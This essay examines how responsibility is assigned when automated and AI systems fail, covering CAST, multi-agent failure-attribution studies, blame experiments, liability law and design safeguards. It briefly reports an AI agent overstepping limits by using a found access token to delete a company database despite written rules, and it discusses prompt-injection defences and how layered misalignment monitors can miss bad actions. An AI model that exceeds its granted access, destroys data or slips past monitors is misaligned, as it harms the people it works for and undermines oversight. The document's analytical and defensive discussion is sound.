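Nancy Leveson developed STPA to find hazards before an accident and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) to investigate accidents afterwards. CAST treats an operator's error as a symptom that needs explaining. In her MIT OpenCourseWare slides, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, she warns that investigators often stop where something broke or an operator made a mistake, although nothing about the accident requires them to stop there.

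MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* repeats one of her examples. Over seven years in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railway workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains by hand. Managers blamed worker error. The government eventually outlawed coupling by hand, so workers could no longer make the error.

A CAST analyst first names the accident and the safety rule that the whole system should have enforced. The analyst then works outwards from the equipment to whoever controlled it, whoever controlled them, and so on, as long as each step helps to explain the loss of control. For each person or organisation, the analyst records what they were responsible for, what they did wrong, what they believed at the time and what made their actions seem reasonable. The last two entries are meant to counter hindsight bias.

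The slides apply this to Comair Flight 5191, which tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006. The runway was too short, and the crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilots' failure to use the available cues to identify their location and to check that they were on the right runway. It listed their irrelevant conversation while taxiing as a contributing factor, along with the aviation regulator's failure to require a specific clearance for each runway crossing.

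Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors expert, reanalysed the crash with CAST. Construction work had changed the route to the runway, but the pilots' chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but Comair left it out of the crew's flight papers, and the controller left it out of the recorded airport broadcast. One tired controller was doing two jobs because the guidance to use two people had only been verbal. The pilots believed that lights were out all over the airport, so an unlit runway did not surprise them. Several of the ten people, groups and organisations in Nelson's analysis could have prevented the crash even if the pilots had been no more careful.

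The comparison is slightly unfair to the NTSB, because a probable cause is only a short summary of a long report. CAST also has weaknesses. It does not rank the causes it finds, and the analyst has to infer what people believed, sometimes from little more than a cockpit recording. Examining ten organisations takes far longer than examining one crew. In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, Wong (2021) found that a lack of time and expertise hindered the use of CAST in hospitals.

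Analysts can ask the same questions about software. Cruise's car pulled over because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and an analyst would then ask why its designers let it move again without checking underneath. Explaining why a neural network misclassified something is harder, because investigators cannot interview it as they could a human operator.

### Finding which AI agent caused a failure

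When several AI agents share a job, the log of a failed attempt can run to more than a hundred steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could identify the responsible agent and step from such a log. They defined a *decisive error* as one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest if there were several.

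The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it saw the whole log at once, and it was right 53.5% of the time. It was best at finding the step when it read the log one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, barely better than the roughly 11.6% expected from random guessing. People often quote 53.5% and 14.2% as if a single method produced both.

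Attribution has since become more accurate. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the wrong answer back through the information that fed into it and mark where errors entered or were corrected. A model then judges, for up to four suspect steps, whether fixing that step would have prevented the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found that newer models do about as well with a simple prompt.

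| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reading step by step, without the correct answer to the task | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o with Liao and colleagues' method | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Best newer models in Zheng and colleagues' tests | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The differences between recent methods are less certain than they look because some of the test sets are small. Liao and colleagues beat the previous best result on long logs by 3.45 percentage points, which is two logs out of 58. The best newer model scored 39.3%, which is 11 logs out of 28. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar 50.0% overall for a method that first removes irrelevant parts of the log. A company that relied on any of these tools would still repair the wrong step about half the time or more.

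Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. For one model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's written answers were right in at most 14.3%. They conclude that the models' internal activity contains information about the failure that is missing from their answers. That may be partly true, but the classifiers, unlike the prompted models, had learned from labelled examples. A classifier could therefore have learned the labellers' habits, such as a tendency to place the error early in the log.

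Poor records cause some of the difficulty. Who&When's logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such logs. They collected 220 failures with complete records, and using the complete records raised the share of correctly identified steps from 17% to 30%. Letting the tool rerun the system from a suspect step raised the share to 33%.

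Chen and colleagues also define responsibility differently from Zhang and colleagues. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Zhang and colleagues would call the invention the decisive error, because it came first and correcting it would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. If the checker were a person, this rule would make that person responsible for every AI error they missed, however convincing.

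Experts often disagree even when they use the same definition. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will see a mistake where another sees a reasonable attempt to write code. The paper argues that language models look much more capable when several expert views count as correct, although this is also an easier test because a model has more ways to be right. Still, the disagreement is a good reason for a company to ask an attribution tool for several possible causes, with an explanation of each, rather than one verdict.

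### Whom people blame

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. Each driver could be a person or a machine, so the cases included a person supervising an autopilot and a machine correcting a person. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly intervened. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it.

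Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame when a human and a machine share the driving of a car. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues worry that juries who think this way will put too little pressure on manufacturers, and they suggest setting safety standards through national laws instead of leaving them to the courts.

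When an error by supervised automation leads to a crash, the supervisor has often failed too. People tend to excuse the machine when both have made a mistake.

In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022), participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

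Other experiments have found that people are harder on machines. *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared a car driving itself with a person driving, and participants blamed the automated car more, even in situations they thought were harder for it. This is compatible with the 2020 result because nobody was sharing control. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) did study shared control, and found that people blamed the automation more for a crash it caused than they blamed the human for an equivalent crash. That conflicts with Awad and colleagues' finding that people treat a single mistake alike whoever makes it.

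These experiments suggest that people blame a machine more when it acts alone than when a person could have stepped in. A company might therefore be blamed less if it keeps a nominal supervisor, even one who can't prevent many accidents. However, the experiments used short descriptions of imaginary crashes, whereas a jury hears days of testimony about what the driver could see and what the company knew.

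### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system they barely control fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a control-room light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. On the Air France flight in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Public accounts of both accidents concentrated on the operators' mistakes. Bainbridge's work helps explain why operators in this position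 fail, and Elish describes how they are blamed afterwards.

The idea applies most clearly when the person could not realistically have done better. Uber's operator is a mixed case, because the company had designed a job that people do badly, but the operator was also looking away from the road. Blame does not always stay with the nearest person. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. In 2022, a jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former Boeing pilot.

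An AI that acts alone has no operator to take the blame for a failure, but other people involved may take it instead. The Waymo worker who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus played a small part in a decision process that the company had designed. At PocketOS, an obvious person to blame was whoever had left a powerful access token in an ordinary file. The company's founder blamed the suppliers instead, and he could do so because he owned the company and published the first account.

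### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that nobody will deserve the blame for some machine failures. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of its actions.

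Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, he argued, its programmers did not choose the act, the commanding officer could not control it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow thought using these weapons would be wrong because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing.

Critics reply that people need not foresee a particular act to be responsible for it. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites, even without knowing whom it will bite. A company that knows its agent deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 jobs has likewise chosen to accept those deletions. Sven Nyholm (2018) argues that an automated car acts under the supervision of people who set its goals, watch its performance and can update it, so they are responsible. This reply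 works well for ordinary errors at a known rate. It is weaker for a kind of failure nobody had reason to expect, and it leaves open how to divide responsibility among hundreds of employees who each did a small part of the work.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem of responsibility into four gaps. There may be nobody who is culpable, nobody who can explain what happened, no way for the public to hold officials to account, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next failure. These gaps can need different remedies. For example, better logs would help someone explain a failure but would not make anyone culpable for it.

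Organisations often try to make it clear who is responsible for a failure by giving a person the final decision. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, list the usual reasons, including the belief that only people can weigh moral considerations and bear responsibility. They object that people are also behind every automated decision, because they chose the data, the rules and the tests. In an experiment on recognising objects in traffic under time pressure, people working alone made errors in about 15% of cases when they had six or eight seconds to decide and 20% when they had five. The AI alone made fewer errors. If a person's final decision is less reliable than the AI's, an organisation that insists on it accepts more errors to have someone to hold responsible.

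*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) proposes a less demanding requirement, that an inquiry should be able to trace every action of the system to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies it. Each part of the system may take a fixed range of actions by itself and must refer anything else upwards. Someone is then responsible for setting each limit, even when nobody approved the individual action.

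### Who is liable

Courts can order a company to pay for a failure without settling the philosophical question of who or what was responsible. The best-known recent case, Benavides v. Tesla, concerned driver assistance. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

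McGee admitted being distracted. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to stop paying attention by exaggerating what Autopilot could do, and that the system should have recognised the SUV and braked. The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that the jury found both the defect and McGee's negligence to be legal causes of the harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla maintained its technology had nothing to do with the crash.

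Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the car switched Autopilot off when a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, but the driver could turn it back on by shifting into park and then into drive. Autopilot had switched off on McGee this way 23 times in three months, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this opinion speculative, but the judge let the jury hear it.

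In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's bill to almost $243 million. The split of fault is consistent with Awad and colleagues' experiment, since both driver and machine had failed and the jurors blamed the driver more. Before the trial, the plaintiffs had offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, and McGee had settled with them separately.

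The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million.

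British law assigns responsibility for a self-driving car's driving in advance. *Building trust and responsibility* recounts that the Law Commissions found levels of automation legally meaningless and concluded that a vehicle should count as either self-driving or not. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 later adopted this approach. When the government authorises a car as self-driving, a named company becomes responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving while the system is on. They must still insure the car, and they lose their protection if they don't take over within the time allowed when the car signals them to.

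The 2024 Act mainly concerns criminal liability and regulation. Compensation falls under a 2018 law, which requires the insurer to pay people harmed by a self-driving car and lets it recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was at fault. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027. The system would not protect a driver like McGee, because his car needed constant supervision. A manufacturer whose system is almost good enough for authorisation may have a reason to keep calling it driver assistance, because the driver then remains responsible for its mistakes.

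The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise from updates they control.

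The table compares what would happen if a car hit a bystander.

| | Florida, driver assistance | Britain, authorised self-driving car | EU, claim against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bystander must show | A defect or negligence that caused the harm | That the car caused the harm while driving itself | A defect that caused the harm, with presumptions in hard cases |
| Effect of an inattentive user | Reduces the manufacturer's share | Usually none, unless the user ignored a request to take over | None on the bystander's claim |
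| Who pays | Each party pays its own share | The insurer, which can recover from the manufacturer | The manufacturer, which may be able to recover part from the driver |

Under the EU directive, a bystander in Benavides's position could therefore claim full compensation from the manufacturer of a defective system, even if the driver was mostly at fault. EU law does not, however, provide for punitive damages. The directive protects only individuals and does not cover data used for work, so a company in PocketOS's position could not use it and would have to rely on its contracts with its suppliers.

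### The Minab school strike

In some cases, outsiders cannot yet answer any of the three questions. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. There are conflicting accounts of what went wrong, each from a party with an interest in the answer.

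| Party | Statement |
|---|---|
| US officials whom the press cites | Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI led to the strike |
| The Pentagon | It had not released its findings by 26 November 2026 |
| Palantir | There is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Anthropic, whose model Claude Maven reportedly used | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike |

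Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports the officials' account and the Pentagon's silence, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's denial. The Next Web reported Amodei's remarks in June 2026.

These statements could all be true if Maven worked as designed on an old record that listed the school as a military site, and a person approved the strike because the system presented it as a valid target. Palantir could then say that its software had not malfunctioned, and Anthropic could say that a human had made the decision. But a system can cause harm without malfunctioning, and automation bias can lead a person to approve the software's choice with little independent judgment.

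A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer than that on the school, since many can work at once and may have prepared targets weeks earlier. To settle the cause, investigators would need to publish the date of the images, when anyone last reviewed the target, what Maven displayed, who approved the strike and what happened to the warnings. Until then, it would be premature to call Minab an AI failure or a human error.

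### How attribution affects what an organisation learns

The cause an organisation settles on largely determines what it changes. If Waymo concluded that its remote worker had been careless about the school bus, it would retrain or dismiss the worker. If it found that the video was unclear or the question badly worded, it would improve the tool for every worker. If it decided that no single answer should be enough to send a car past a school bus, it would change the car's rules, and a careless answer would do less harm. All three explanations could be correct, but retraining one worker would leave the other 70 or so on duty with the same tool and rules.

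Wong reports that hospitals' detailed analyses of incidents tend to focus on errors by frontline staff and to assign blame, and that harmful events recur because nobody addresses the causes. Blame also discourages staff from reporting near misses.

Software engineers can also blame the wrong AI agent for a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, because the agent that exposes a fault may have acted reasonably on bad information from another. Engineers who blamed that agent would repair a working component, and their next test might pass by luck. Even an inaccurate attribution tool can help them avoid this if they use it on many failures. When Zhang and colleagues added up their results for one system, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, although they were usually wrong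 about the exact step. A company could reasonably use such totals to decide which agent to improve first, but not to decide who should pay for a particular failure.

Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety" in her slides, and some laws keep the search for causes apart from the search for someone to punish. US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Britain's 2024 Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their job is to reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability.

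This is good advice for an investigation but incomplete as a policy, because companies also respond to the prospect of paying damages. Lawsuits can reveal facts that a company would not have volunteered. The Benavides case put McGee's 23 lockouts on the public record, and the punitive award gives every carmaker a reason to ask how easily a driver can get around its warnings. But the threat of a large award can also make a company's lawyers reluctant to let engineers write down what went wrong, which is a reason to give investigators legal access to the data instead of relying on companies to share it.

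Failures are hardest to learn from when they cross company boundaries. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that failures can arise between the agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls reach. An airline's refund agent and a customer's booking agent might each follow their instructions and still cancel the wrong flight. The airline would have half of the record and the company that supplied the customer's agent would have the other half, and each could honestly conclude that its own agent had done nothing wrong.

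## Which design measures carry over and how well they have been tested

Some safeguards work whether or not a person takes part in each decision. Others keep a supervisor alert or make up for having no supervisor. Hardly any studies have compared accidents in AI systems with and without a particular safeguard, so most of the evidence comes from related work such as airport screening, from laboratory tasks, and from companies' accounts of their own products.

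### Measures that serve both arrangements

An AI agent can't delete a database that it has no permission to delete. Limited permissions work even when nobody notices a mistake, whether it came from poor reasoning, hidden instructions or a careless approval. PocketOS had given its agent written rules, but the agent found a token that allowed it to delete anything in the account.

Restricting an agent reduces how much it gets done. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) measured this loss in a system called CaMeL. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would send data to someone who should not receive it. The reviewers in Hossain's experiment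 had to make a similar check themselves when an agent asked to send raw invoices under a harmless file name.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark of office, banking and travel work, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The loss seems modest, though the models tested are now old and someone still has to write the rules about who may receive what. CaMeL also doesn't stop an agent whose job is issuing refunds from refunding the wrong customer.

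Mistakes of that kind are less serious if someone can undo them. A company can keep deleted files for 30 days, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or save a copy of a record before an agent changes it. This helps only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be undone. PocketOS discovered its loss the same day, so a 30-day hold would have saved the database. A missed cancer may take a year to come to light, and rereading the stored image then cannot undo the delay in treatment. Engineers have restored data from backups for decades, so the method itself needs no trial, but each organisation needs to test whether its own backup would survive the same mistake as the original.

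Independent monitoring aims to shorten the time before someone notices a problem. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The next layers are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic for problems the monitors missed.

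Layering monitors can greatly reduce resource-intensive checking, but it doesn't always add protection. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of bad actions and their errors are independent. If both examine everything, together they catch 99%. If the second examines only what the first has flagged, and both must agree before anyone steps in, they catch 81%, and the second monitor mainly reduces false alarms.

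The best direct comparison of an automated monitor with people is Anthropic's test of its own product, in which the monitor stopped far more of the obviously dangerous commands than human testers did. AI models often share errors, so a monitor from the same model family as the agent may do worse on the agent's subtler mistakes.

### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

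The United States responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names. Pilots can be honest because the people who read the reports have no power to punish them. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

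The system has collected more than two million reports, and it clearly uncovers hazards that no accident has yet revealed. It is much harder to show how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same fifty years. NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is, since reporting is voluntary.

AI companies have begun to do something similar. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues. *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (ABC News, 2026) describes the disclosures as the start of regular tracking. This is useful, but an internal process has the same weakness as United's warning in 1974: other companies learn of a near miss only if the first one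 publishes it. An AI industry version of the NASA system would need a body that all the companies trust and that does not regulate them.

A radiologist who almost follows an AI's wrong suggestion can report the near miss. When an AI acts alone, near misses have to be found through logs, audits or the staff who maintain the system, so somebody must decide in advance what the software should record.

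### Releasing a system in stages

Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, which began in October 2026, moves one system from working in a team with doctors to acting alone. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight for the company, Nolla Health. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

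The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months and states that doing so is not an endorsement. Patients who are physically harmed can still seek compensation under any law the agreement does not waive.

Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. By the rule of three, 500 cases without a serious error show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. If the AI makes a serious error with one patient in 1,000, the chance that it affects at least one of the first 500 is 39%, and the chance for the first 100 is only 10%. The short list of mild treatments probably does more to limit rare harms than the reviews. Moving on after a set number of patients is also risky, because a popular service could reach its 500th patient before the first ones know whether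 their treatment has worked.

In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When they asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

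The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had doubts. The second doctor might have objected to some renewals that the first approved, but did not see those cases. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question it should have asked. They were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review.

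Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases in the next phase. At that rate, if one renewal in 1,000 contains a particular error, reviewers will see it about once in every 10,000 renewals. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the programme only after launch. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) also considers the pilot a poor model for regulation.

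AI developers stage their releases too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. But an early stage can reveal a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur during that stage. Waymo's 2025 software, for example, had a fault in how it responded to school buses. If Waymo had tried the software on a few cars in July, it might have missed the fault, because those cars would have met hardly any school buses during the summer break.

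### Measures for teams

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), by Gary Klein and colleagues, describes what a machine would need to work with people as a colleague does. Two of the requirements are that each team member can predict what the others will do and can redirect them when priorities shift. Another is that the machine makes its difficulties obvious, so that people learn of a problem before the machine reaches the limit of what it can handle.

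The paper's argument is based on research into human teamwork, but later experiments support the part about predictability. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) let people learn when an AI tended to be wrong, then replaced it with a more accurate version that made different mistakes. The new version could make the team less accurate because people kept trusting it in cases where the old one had been right. A hospital that updates its software should therefore tell radiologists how the software's mistakes have changed as well as how much rarer they are.

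There is less evidence on redirecting an AI. Participants in the Magentic-UI study could edit the agent's plan and take over its browser, but many of their tasks still went wrong. Such controls are of little use to someone who has not noticed a problem.

Mitchell and colleagues collected measures meant to help people notice. They took most of them from research on attention and on how people use computers, and added some ideas of their own. In their paper they argue for the measures but don't test them, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

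#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who records a judgement first cannot simply adopt the AI's answer, and others can later check how often the two disagreed. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation, but they still followed it fairly often. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem for a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction.

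*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Relying less on the AI is valuable if the reviewer is good at the task, but can lower accuracy if the AI is much better.

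#### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to treat an expert's attention as scarce. An agent would work within set limits and finish a sensible unit of routine work before presenting it for review. Software would check anything that does not need judgement.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the number of requests matters. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders shown to 112 clinicians. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may have involved more complicated patients. Fewer requests also do not necessarily get better answers. In Yan's experiment, the people who answered the fewest requests blocked the least overreach. How the organisation chooses which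 requests to keep probably matters more than how many it keeps.

#### Planted errors

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so many airports use software that adds a picture of one to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and reveals the test once the screener has responded. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI's output in the same way. A reviewer who misses several might need a break, different work or more training.

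In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses during the long stretches when targets were rare. Other researchers found that some of these misses were hasty key presses that people would have corrected if the experiment had let them, so the effect of rarity may be smaller in real work.

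A reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day from an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases would encounter a real error about once a week. Planting two errors a day would raise the error rate in those outputs from 0.1% to about 1.1%. After 20 working days, the organisation would have 40 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about 15 percentage points. That estimate would be precise enough to detect that a reviewer had stopped checking, but not that their catch rate had fallen slightly.

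Planted errors make people more willing to report a problem, so they may also increase false overrides. The organisation must also ensure that a planted error never takes effect, for example by removing a false "normal" result before it reaches a patient.

This measure partly carries over to an AI acting alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports the problem or invents a summary.

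#### Rotation and practice without AI

Rotation and enforced breaks are meant to prevent tiredness. EU rules, for example, normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images before a break of at least 10 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested a related idea in a breast screening trial with almost 1.2 million women in England. The second radiologist read each batch of mammograms either in the same order as the first or in reverse. If radiologists grew less alert towards the end of a batch, reversing the order should have helped, because the two would no longer be tired when reading the same women's mammograms. It made no difference to the number of cancers they found.

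That result suggests that not every long reading session needs breaking up. It is only loosely relevant to AI supervision, because the radiologists read every image themselves and an average batch covered about 32 women. Watching software that is almost always right may be more tiring than doing the work.

Practice without AI addresses the slower loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted and that the Polish colonoscopy study may have detected. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their control of the aircraft was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what came next and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that practice should cover the thinking as well as the hand movements. A radiologist who reads a weekly batch without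 AI practises both, and the clinic can use the results to check how good its fallback is. Nobody has yet shown how much practice is enough.

#### Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary

Someone who benefits when an AI's output is approved has a reason to review it less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose giving the review to someone else and removing targets that reward the reviewer for volume. Doctronic's use of its own doctors as reviewers shows how easily the same people can both review the output and benefit from its approval, even if every doctor is honest.

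The strongest evidence comes from pollution inspections. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the roles.

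The same principle applies to auditors of an AI that acts alone. But separation often means the auditor knows less about the work. An independent reviewer of a coding agent, for instance, may not know which files are critical to the company.

### Measures for an AI acting alone

Operating limits are the simplest protection for a system with no supervisor. They restrict where the system works, how fast it moves or which cases it accepts. Doctronic, for example, left all injectable drugs off its drug list. Such limits are dependable because ordinary software can enforce them, just as a fence can keep people out of a vehicle depot. A limit such as "only typical acne" or "only clearly normal mammograms" is weaker because the AI itself has to judge which cases qualify. If it is confidently wrong about whether a case qualifies, the limit fails too.

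#### A simple backup controller

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a way to use software that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a much simpler, thoroughly verified controller as backup. A monitor switches to the backup before the system leaves the range of conditions from which the backup can recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller has a backup based on the well-proven design of the older 747.

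Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup takes half a second to apply the brakes and then slows the car at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 25 × 0.5 + 25² ÷ 12 ≈ 65 metres

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 2.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to intervene when the obstacle is about 67 metres away. Engineers can verify this rule without knowing anything about the neural network that normally drives.

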